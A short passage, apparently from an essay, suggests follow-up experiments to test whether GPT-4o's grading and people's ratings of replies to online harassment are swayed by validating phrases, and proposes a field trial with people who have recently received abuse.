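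Researchers could also add validating phrases to the professionals' replies and remove them from the models' replies, to see whether GPT-4o's marks change more than people's ratings do. Another test would be to grade the replies to "You are a loser" as if they answered one of the death wishes, which should lower the marks for perspective-taking.

None of this would show whether the replies helped. The 239 of 431 participants who had experienced online harassment gave similar ratings, but they too were imagining this incident. Researchers could run a trial with people who had just received abuse and ask them a week later whether they had used the advice and would turn to the same source again.
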